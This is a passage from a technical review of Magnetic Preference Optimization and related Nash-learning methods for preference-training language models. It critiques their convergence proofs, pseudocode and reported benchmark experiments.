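The pseudocode sets η to 1 − k/Tₖ, where k counts the updates since the start of training. With that definition, η would reach zero when the magnet is first replaced and then become negative, so the count presumably restarts with each round. If so, the penalty for leaving the current policy grows during each round, and the policy changes less and less before it becomes the new magnet.

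The reward is a larger uncertainty. With a discount factor δ, the advantage of token t is

A(t) = R(t) + δR(t+1) + δ²R(t+2) + … − b,

where every R equals P(y ≻ y′) and b is the baseline. In the general-purpose experiment δ is 1, so the rewards of a 200-token response that wins half the time add up to 100, while those of a 100-token response that wins 90% of the time add up to only 90. This would encourage long responses. In the safety experiments δ is 0.95, which limits the sum to 20 times the win probability and makes length matter little beyond about 100 tokens. A baseline of one half makes sense only if the preference counts once per response, so the actual code may differ from the pseudocode.

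The safety experiments use α = 0.2 and three rounds. The general-purpose experiment uses α = 0.3 and divides 30,000 prompts evenly among four rounds. Wang and colleagues gave a PPO baseline batches of 64 prompts to match MPO's settings, which suggests about 117 updates per round if MPO uses each prompt once.

### MPO-RT: putting the penalty in the reward

A variant called MPO-RT, for "reward transformation", moves the magnet's pull into the reward:

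R = P(y ≻ y′) − α ln( π(y)/ρ(y) ).

The objective keeps only the penalty for leaving the current policy. This is mirror descent on the regularized game, so by Proposition D.7 it should give the same updates as MPO after a small change in step size. For example, at α = 0.2 and η = 1, the matching step size is 0.83.

In practice, MPO-RT improved the model much less than MPO did. Noise is a more likely explanation than Wang and colleagues' distinction between MPO-RT's penalty as a hard constraint and MPO's as a soft one. A large enough gain in win rate can outweigh either penalty. MPO computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position and differentiates it directly, whereas MPO-RT uses only the log ratio of the sampled response, which varies a lot from one response to the next. Proposition D.7 assumes exact updates, so it does not rule out such a difference.

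The temperature α also differed, at 0.2 in MPO and 0.02 in MPO-RT. If both programs add up the rewards over tokens as the pseudocode describes, these two values are not on the same scale. MPO-RT sums the preference and the penalty together, so their ratio stays the same. MPO sums only the preference, which makes its penalty up to 20 times weaker relative to the preference when δ is 0.95. Its α of 0.2 would then act like about 0.01 on MPO-RT's scale. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of MPO-RT's weaker result comes from the placement of the penalty.

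### What converges, and how fast

Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that MPO "attains a linear convergence rate" and that its current policy converges to the equilibrium of the original game. Separate theorems support these two claims, but no theorem in the paper proves linear convergence to the original game's equilibrium.

| Result | What it assumes about each round | What it concludes |
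|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3.2 | Fixed magnet, exact scores, small enough steps | Linear convergence to the regularized equilibrium |
| Theorem 3.4 | An exact solution of the regularized game | The magnets converge to an original equilibrium, with no rate |
| Theorem 3.7 | Infinitely many updates | The same as Theorem 3.4 |
| Theorem F.4 | An approximate solution, with a smooth ψ | The duality gap falls as 1/√K over K rounds |

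Theorem 3.2 restates the main result of Sokota and colleagues, a linear rate of convergence to the regularized equilibrium. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a rate of 1/√k for ordinary mirror descent, but that rate is for convergence to an equilibrium of the original game.

Lemma 3.6 applies the linear rate to a round of Tₖ updates, over which the divergence from the regularized equilibrium falls by a factor of at least (1+ηα)^Tₖ. These factors do not simply multiply across rounds, because each new magnet creates a new regularized game with a different equilibrium. The paper uses the same symbol for all these equilibria, which makes the lemma look stronger than it is.

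According to Theorem 3.7, magnets that move every Tₖ updates converge to the original equilibrium. The theorem does not require Tₖ to be large, but its proof first lets Tₖ go to infinity, which makes every round exact, and then uses Theorem 3.4. Some condition on the size of Tₖ is necessary, because the policy in the three-action game can spiral outward when the magnet moves too often.

### The proof for exact rounds

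The proof of Theorem 3.4 relies on Lemma 3.3, according to which each new magnet is closer to the set of equilibria than the previous one. The lemma concerns a game with the penalty KL(π, ρ), where the new policy comes first. But its proof uses the derivative of KL(ρ, π), where the old magnet comes first, so it applies to a different regularized game.

The two penalties lead to different policies. In the three-action game with the magnet (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and α = ½, the regularized equilibrium is (0.644, 0.193, 0.163) under the penalty MPO uses and about (0.622, 0.207, 0.171) under the penalty in the proof.

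Lemma 3.3 is nevertheless true, because Lemma F.2 in the paper's appendix proves the proximal-point inequality with the divergence in the correct order.

The proof of Theorem 3.4 is then by contradiction. Suppose the divergence from the nearest equilibrium levels off at some positive value b. All the magnets then lie in the set of policies whose divergence is between b and its starting value. This set is closed and bounded, and a small change in the magnet causes only a small change in the regularized equilibrium. If every policy in the set lowers the divergence, there is a smallest drop, and enough rounds would bring the divergence below b.

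However, the set can include policies that give some responses zero probability, and for these the drop may be zero. Suppose responses x and y tie, x always beats z, and z always beats y. A magnet with probabilities (0.1, 0.9, 0) on x, y and z is not an equilibrium, since z beats it 90% of the time. But the magnet does not move, because z can never gain probability once it has none, and x and y score the same. This matters for language models because an equilibrium policy usually gives most responses zero probability.

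This example shows a gap in the proof but does not contradict the theorem, which starts from a magnet that gives every response positive probability. From such a start, the magnets cannot converge to (0.1, 0.9, 0). Near that point, z's win rate would be about 0.4 above the policy's own average, so each round would multiply z's probability by at least about exp(0.4/α). At α = 0.2 that is a factor of about 7, so z's probability could not fall to zero.

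### Approximate solutions

Theorem F.4 allows each round to end before the policy exactly reaches the regularized equilibrium. Its 1/√K bound on the duality gap is the paper's only convergence rate for the original game.

The theorem requires the gradient of ψ, the function that defines the distance between policies, to change at a bounded rate. Negative entropy, which produces the KL divergence used in MPO, does not meet this condition, and the proof uses half the squared Euclidean norm instead. The convergence rate, like the one Abe and colleagues proved, therefore applies to squared Euclidean distance rather than KL divergence.

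Each round must also be more accurate when more rounds are planned. For K planned rounds, the proof requires each round to shrink the distance from the regularized equilibrium by a factor of K⁴. The linear convergence rate keeps the number of updates manageable. In the three-action game with Euclidean distance and α = ½, the largest allowed step is ⅔, and at that step size 100 rounds would need about 130 updates each.

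Chen and colleagues object that preference-game algorithms typically rely on regularization, which leaves an unavoidable bias in the original game's duality gap. This objection applies when the magnet is fixed. Moving the magnet removes the bias in the limit if each round solves its regularized game accurately enough, so MPO's guarantee depends on that accuracy.

### The effect of a fixed opponent

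In the theorems, each score is the win rate against the opponent's current policy. In the paper's Equation 7, which adapts the update to language models, and in the pseudocode, the opponent's response instead comes from the reference policy ρ. The scores q(y) = P(y ≻ ρ) therefore stay constant throughout the round. Wang and colleagues do not work out the consequences, which follow from the closed form of the update.

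Suppose that every response has its own probability and that all updates are exact. At the start of a round, the policy equals ρ. From then on, it always has the form

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp( s q(y) ),

where s starts at zero. Substituting this into the update rule gives the next value of s:

s′ = (s + η)/(1+ηα), and so 1/α − s′ = (1/α − s)/(1+ηα).

The distance between s and 1/α shrinks by the same factor at every update. After Tₖ updates with a constant step size,

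s = [ 1 − (1+ηα)^(−Tₖ) ] / α.

The next magnet is therefore proportional to ρ(y) exp( s P(y ≻ ρ) ). This is one step of multiplicative weights with step size s, so a round has the same effect as a single step of ordinary mirror descent, however many updates it contains. The same holds for MPO-RT, because exact updates make the two versions equivalent.

The proximal-point step that Theorem 3.4 relies on has almost the same formula, with 1/α in place of s, but its scores are win rates against the new magnet instead of the old one. This change makes the magnets spiral inward. With win rates against the old magnet, the KL divergence from the equilibrium of the three-action game cannot fall for any values of α, η and Tₖ.

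For α = ½ and long rounds, s is almost exactly 2. Starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the magnets then follow the same path as plain mirror descent with a step size of 2. After six rounds, the divergence has risen from 0.241 to 0.620, and the best reply wins 86% of the time. If each round had instead found the regularized equilibrium, the divergence would have fallen to 0.061, and the best reply would win 64% of the time.

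The next table shows the factor by which one round multiplies the KL divergence near uniform play, again with α = ½ and η = 2. A factor below one means the magnets approach the equilibrium.

| Updates per round (Tₖ) | Opponent is the current policy | Opponent is the old magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.083 | 1.083 |
| 2 | 1.028 | 1.188 |
| 3 | 0.926 | 1.255 |
| 5 | 0.779 | 1.313 |
| 10 | 0.747 | 1.333 |

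With one update per round, the two versions are identical, because the current policy still equals the magnet when the program computes the scores. Longer rounds make learning more stable against the current policy but less stable against a fixed opponent, so letting Tₖ go to infinity does not bring the published algorithm any closer to Theorem 3.7.

Lemma 3.6 also fails under Equation 7, although it refers to that equation. In a long round against a fixed opponent, the policy approaches the best penalized reply to the old magnet, which usually differs from the regularized equilibrium. In the first round of the example, the policy approaches (0.698, 0.173, 0.129) instead of (0.644, 0.193, 0.163). However long the round lasts, its divergence from the regularized equilibrium levels off at about 0.008 instead of approaching zero, as it would if the lemma held.

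The average-policy guarantee of multiplicative weights also applies to the average of the magnets, but using that average would require storing a model from every round. The guarantee is also uninformative for long rounds at α = 0.2, where s is about 5, because the bound on exploitability never falls below 0.63 and exploitability can be at most 0.5.

### How much this matters for language models

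A fixed opponent causes no harm when each response has a quality h(y) and preferences follow the simple transitive model P(y ≻ y′) = 1/2 + h(y) − h(y′). Changing the opponent then shifts all scores by the same amount, which does not affect the update. Long rounds therefore produce the same magnets with either opponent.

The earlier example of good and bad responses has this form, so three long rounds at α = 0.2 raise the share of good responses from 1% to 95% with either opponent. MPO can therefore work well for prompts where people mostly agree on which responses are better, even though its theorems do not describe the published algorithm.

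When preferences are cyclic, a stronger cycle does more damage. Suppose α = 0.2 and three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 52% of the time, about as strong as the cycle among image generators in the Chatbot Arena votes. Each long round then increases the divergence from uniform play by about 0.3%, so the divergence takes roughly 200 rounds to double. If three equal groups of raters instead produce two-thirds majorities, the divergence grows by about 23% per round near uniform play.

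MPO's experiments also stop after three or four rounds, which leaves little time for a spiral to develop. The next table shows three long rounds of the game with majorities of two thirds, starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with α = 0.2.

| | Final policy | KL(u, π) | Win rate of the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.241 | 55.0% |
| Opponent is the current policy | 0.542, 0.129, 0.329 | 0.159 | 56.9% |
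| Opponent is the old magnet | 0.642, 0.073, 0.286 | 0.341 | 59.5% |

Only learning against the current policy makes progress as measured by the divergence. The two cases differ much less in exploitability, and both end with a policy that is easier to beat than the original. An experiment of this length could easily miss the effect, especially if it tests the model on benchmarks or against its earlier versions instead of training a best reply.

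Neural networks also make the updates smaller than the exact formula implies. The general-purpose experiment uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so four gradient steps may move the policy only a short distance toward the exact solution. If this makes each round act like one with a smaller s, the outward drift shrinks faster than the useful progress. Halving s halves the change in log odds between good and bad responses but cuts the drift per round in a weak cycle to about a quarter. The policy still spirals outward with smaller steps, so the same problem returns over many rounds.

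For these reasons, the fixed opponent is a modest practical concern in short runs. But the same reasons weaken the case for MPO's theoretical advantage. When one response beats all others, idealized mirror descent already converges without a magnet. The magnet matters most when preferences are cyclic, but in that case a fixed opponent cancels the magnet's stabilizing effect.

To fix this, the program can draw both y and y′ from the current policy and use the frozen copy only to calculate the magnet's pull. This doesn't require storing another model, because the current policy is already in memory. With exact updates and a small enough step size, each round would then satisfy Lemma 3.6, and long rounds would approximate the proximal-point method. Wang and colleagues tested versions with a fixed reference policy, with clipping in place of a KL penalty, and without self-play, but they did not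 compare a fixed opponent with one updated throughout the round.

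## Experiments with language models

Wang and colleagues tested MPO in two short series of training runs, one on safety and one on general ability. MPO improved on the starting model in both, but they did not measure how close the final policy was to an equilibrium. Experiments with INPO and COMAL, two related methods whose opponent changes at every update, give a better idea of which parts of the theory matter in practice.

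### Safety training with Gemma-2B

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, on example answers and then trained it with MPO for three rounds. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-Harmless, two datasets for training models to avoid harmful responses. Another Gemma-2B served as the preference model. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, the preference model scored 81.4% on safety but only 42.3% on difficult chat comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

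Two outside models evaluated the results. The first, a cost model not used in training, assigns lower costs to safer responses. The second, GPT-4o, compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o wins | GPT-4o losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | | |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 21.7% |
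| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 10.8% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 9.6% |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 15.7% |
| MPO-RT, round 1 | 4.36 | | | |
| MPO-RT, round 2 | 0.83 | | | |
| MPO-RT, round 3 | −4.81 | | | |

The GPT-4o percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 questions, with 66 wins, 8 losses and 9 ties after the third round. With a sample that small, the win rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The improvement over the starting model is far larger than that, but the increase from 58 to 66 wins in the last round could be partly chance. GPT-4o's instructions also put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, so a model could do well by refusing more requests.

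The run without self-play used the same number of prompts but kept the starting model as the opponent. MPO's first round uses that opponent too, so this run should resemble a first round three times as long. The extra training lowered the cost on PKU-SafeRLHF only from −3.76 to −4.18, and the other two measures were worse than after MPO's first round. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy overfits to a fixed opponent. A policy that nearly always beats the starting model also has little to gain from improving further, which would explain why progress stalls but not why two of the measures get worse.

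MPO-RT ended only slightly ahead of the run without self-play, though the difference in temperature scales may explain part of its gap to MPO.

### The fixed-magnet ablation

In another test, Wang and colleagues kept the magnet fixed at the starting model. MPO with a moving magnet did significantly better, which they take as support for the theory that training with a fixed magnet converges only to the regularized equilibrium. Replacing the KL penalty with clipping also made MPO perform worse.

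However, moving the magnet reduces the bias of the regularized equilibrium and also lets the policy move further from the starting model. A model that often answers harmful requests must change a lot to become safe. If almost everyone prefers the safe answers, any method that allows a larger change should score better, even if it cannot handle cyclic preferences.

A fixed magnet at a lower temperature would also allow a larger change, as in the earlier example of good and bad responses. A fairer ablation would therefore tune the fixed magnet's temperature or compare the two methods at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

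### General benchmarks with Llama-3-8B

In the second series of experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on example answers and then ran four rounds of MPO on 30,000 prompts covering general instructions, reasoning and conversation. They evaluated the model on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a set of six difficult benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting model | After four rounds | Change |
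|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 41.63 | 42.97 | +1.34 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 48.54 | 51.38 | +2.84 |
| Math Hard | 4.87 | 5.06 | +0.19 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.95 | 30.54 | +1.59 |
| MUSR (multistep reasoning) | 42.32 | 40.87 | −1.45 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 32.64 | 32.85 | +0.21 |
| Average | 33.16 | 33.95 | +0.79 |

The average reached 33.75 after the first round, so the three later rounds added only 0.20 points. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, which preference training may not change much. The small gain is therefore weak evidence about how well MPO satisfies preferences.

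Wang and colleagues also used MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with human votes on Chatbot Arena. MPO's score rose over the four rounds and ended significantly higher than the scores of PPO and Iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new responses and trains on them with DPO. Iterative DPO generally did better than PPO, and selecting its training pairs from eight responses per prompt instead of four improved its score.

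Both baselines learned from a reward model, which Wang and colleagues trained on the same data as MPO's preference model. The two models were about equally accurate on RewardBench, so a difference in their accuracy probably doesn't explain MPO's lead. However, the baselines mostly ran with default settings. The comparison also includes no other methods for preference games, such as Nash-MD or INPO, so it cannot show whether MPO's moving magnet is better than a fixed reference policy.

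### INPO: a fixed reference and a changing opponent

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies mirror descent to the regularized preference game, with the starting model as the fixed reference. By Proposition D.7, an exact INPO update is therefore a magnetic mirror descent update with a fixed magnet. Unlike in MPO, the opponent is always the current policy, as the convergence theorem requires.

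The exact update needs every response's win rate q(y) against the current policy, and estimating each one separately would take many comparisons. INPO avoids this by working with pairs of responses. With η̄ as the step size on the regularized game, define for any candidate policy π

h(y, y′) = ln( π(y)/π(y′) ) − αη̄ ln( ρ(y)/ρ(y′) ) − (1−αη̄) ln( πₜ(y)/πₜ(y′) ).

The closed form of the update makes h(y, y′) equal to η̄[q(y) − q(y′)] for every pair. INPO samples two responses from the current policy, asks the preference model for the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻, and trains the next policy to minimize the average of

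( h(y⁺, y⁻) − η̄/2 )².

A single comparison shows only which response won. But the current policy generates both responses, so a response's results average out to its win rate against that policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss function based on single comparisons differs from the one based on exact win rates only by a constant, so both have the same solution.

In the experiments, the current policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and training used the best and the worst. A knockout tournament identified these two in eleven comparisons. This selection gives a clearer training signal, but because the two responses are not random samples, the proof no longer applies exactly.

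The next table shows results for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B after three iterations with preference-model labels. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard scores are win rates against reference answers from GPT-4 models, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2% | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
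| INPO without the reference penalty | 41.6% | 36.5% | 8.31 |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

INPO without the reference penalty is ordinary mirror descent, but it did only slightly worse than full INPO. SPPO also approximates ordinary mirror descent, yet it scored almost nine points lower on AlpacaEval than INPO without the penalty. In these short runs, how a method estimated its update mattered much more than the magnet.

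INPO scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval when trained on labels from a preference model, but 37.6% with labels from a reward model, which cannot represent cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence for general preferences, but they also note that preference models are more accurate than reward models on RewardBench. More accurate labels could explain the difference even if the preferences contain no cycles.

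*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* tested INPO independently on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with three training runs per setting. With the default step size, INPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.8% to 53.7%, judged by GPT-4o mini. With a step size eight times as large and a temperature a quarter as high, the win rate fell to 30.2%, and every run ended below the starting model on all four benchmark measures. This fits the theory that a weaker magnet needs smaller steps, although neural-network training can also become unstable for other reasons. The labels came from a reward model, so cyclic preferences on individual prompts were not the cause.

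The same paper proves that INPO can need exponentially more samples as the temperature falls. This happens when the policy almost never writes the responses that would reveal its weaknesses. In the paper's worst case at α = 0.01, the policy is still far from equilibrium with 90% probability after 1.8 billion samples. The linear convergence rate of magnetic mirror descent avoids this problem only because it assumes exact scores for all responses, including those the policy has never produced.

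### COMAL: replacing the reference in INPO

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) adds an outer loop to INPO. It first solves the game regularized toward the starting model, then makes the solution the new reference and repeats. This is the moving-magnet method, and the opponent keeps changing during each stage. COMAL therefore follows the convergence theory more closely than the published version of MPO does.

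Their convergence theorem, which resembles that of Perolat and colleagues, assumes that each stage is solved exactly and that the equilibrium uses every response the starting model can produce. It gives no convergence rate.

**A cyclic game with three responses.** Liu and colleagues first tested COMAL on a game in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. In its only equilibrium, a, b and c have probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. All methods started from probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

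With exact scores, mirror descent moved away from the equilibrium, while COMAL converged to it. When the methods learned from many sampled comparisons, iterative IPO and SPPO behaved like mirror descent. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave one response almost every time, because each new round of comparisons favored a different response. INPO settled at its regularized equilibrium, which differs from the original equilibrium.

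The experiment did not include MPO, but with exact updates, MPO's fixed opponent would have kept it from approaching the equilibrium too.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, on about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They split the prompts into six parts and trained for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes over the data. In each iteration, the language model wrote five responses per prompt, and an eight-billion-parameter preference model picked the best and the worst for training.

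Liu and colleagues used two versions of INPO as baselines, one with a small penalty (1/η̄ = 0.002) and one with a large penalty (1/η̄ = 0.01). COMAL was identical to the small-penalty version for the first two passes. They then replaced the reference and raised 1/η̄ to 0.01 to make training more stable. They used the same preference model to compare the best checkpoint from each method on the AlpacaEval instructions.

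| Opponent | COMAL's win rate | Small-penalty INPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% | 73.7% |
| DPO | 70.6% | 66.2% |
| IPO | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| INPO, large penalty | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| INPO, small penalty | 51.3% | 50.0% |

COMAL beat every other method, but it only narrowly beat small-penalty INPO. Its win rate against small-penalty INPO was 51.3%, or 413 wins and 392 losses on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. That is 1.3 percentage points above 50%, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points.

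The training curves are better evidence of a benefit. Both versions of INPO began to decline after the fifth pass, while COMAL kept improving until the sixth. Iterative IPO, which has no reference penalty, improved fastest at first but soon fell behind as its responses quickly grew longer.

It is unclear how much of this benefit came from the new reference, because Liu and colleagues changed the penalty strength at the same time. They raised 1/η̄ from 0.002 to 0.01, which lowered the target η̄/2 in the loss from 250 to 50. They did not test the stronger penalty with the old reference.

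The settings are also far outside the range the theory covers. Liu and colleagues fixed αη̄ at one third, so the small-penalty temperature was about 0.00067. At that temperature, their theorem for the inner loop allows a step size of at most 0.0013, but the step size in the formula was 500. The learning rate and the number of gradient steps must have kept the actual changes much smaller than the formula implies.

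Such a low temperature also weakens the case for replacing the reference to remove bias. The relative odds of two responses at the exact regularized equilibrium could differ from those under the original reference by a factor of up to exp(1500), or about 10⁶⁵¹, so the reference would hardly restrict the equilibrium. More likely, neither method came close to its equilibrium, and the new settings helped by making the remaining training more stable.

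### An independent comparison with MPO

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* independently tests MPO, using unpublished code from MPO's developers with minor changes. The starting model was a two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, and the prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF. Training ran for ten epochs with each method. The researchers then selected each method's two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the starting model and compared them with those from other methods. Each range in the last column covers the four matches between two methods' checkpoints.

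| Method | Win rate against the starting model | MPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | 46.9–49.4% |
| Nash-MD | 72.8–72.9% | 50.8–53.6% |
| Mirror descent on the regularized game | 71.8–72.8% | 52.8–54.8% |
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | |
| Online IPO 2 | 66.3–66.8% | 57.2–59.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.1–55.2% | 66.8–68.9% |

MPO came second to EGPO in direct matches. It had a small lead over Nash-MD and mirror descent, which both used a fixed reference. Nash-MD-PG did much worse than Nash-MD, though it has the same target and differs only in implementation. This shows that implementation can affect results more than the choice of algorithm. As in the COMAL experiment, the preference model that guided training also judged the results.

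The researchers call the preferences non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but had a lower win rate against the starting model. But both methods beat the starting model, so these results do not form a cycle, and the direct matches rank the models consistently from EGPO down to the starting model. A single score for each model would not predict the exact win rates, but this can happen when models differ in which prompts they handle well.

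A limited search of preprints found no other independent comparison that includes MPO and no replication on a current model, though the search did not target replications. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, published in June 2026, still used a Llama 3 model from 2024 and did not include MPO or COMAL in its main comparison.

### Exploitability, cycles and long runs

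None of these language-model experiments trained an opponent to beat the final policy, so their matches against existing models give only a lower bound on exploitability. For instance, one EGPO checkpoint won 53.1% of its comparisons with an MPO checkpoint, so the MPO checkpoint's exploitability is at least 0.031. The true value could be much higher, as it was for PPO in Dark Hex.

The experiments also did not measure how often the preference models produce cycles among responses to the same prompt. A useful test would compare fixed and moving magnets on prompts with strong cycles. Varying the opponent separately would show whether MPO's frozen copy causes the outward spiral the theory predicts.

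Most of the comparisons report a single result for each method, without the variation between training runs. The exception is *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, whose three INPO runs had standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and of 1.9 to 5.4 points on Arena-Hard. Differences as small as COMAL's 1.3-point lead could therefore disappear if the researchers repeated the training.

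Little is known about what happens after many magnet replacements, because MPO's tests were short and Liu and colleagues describe only one replacement of COMAL's reference. To detect a drift toward responses that the preference model wrongly favors, researchers would need to track the KL divergence from the original model and have independent judges, preferably people, evaluate the responses after each replacement.
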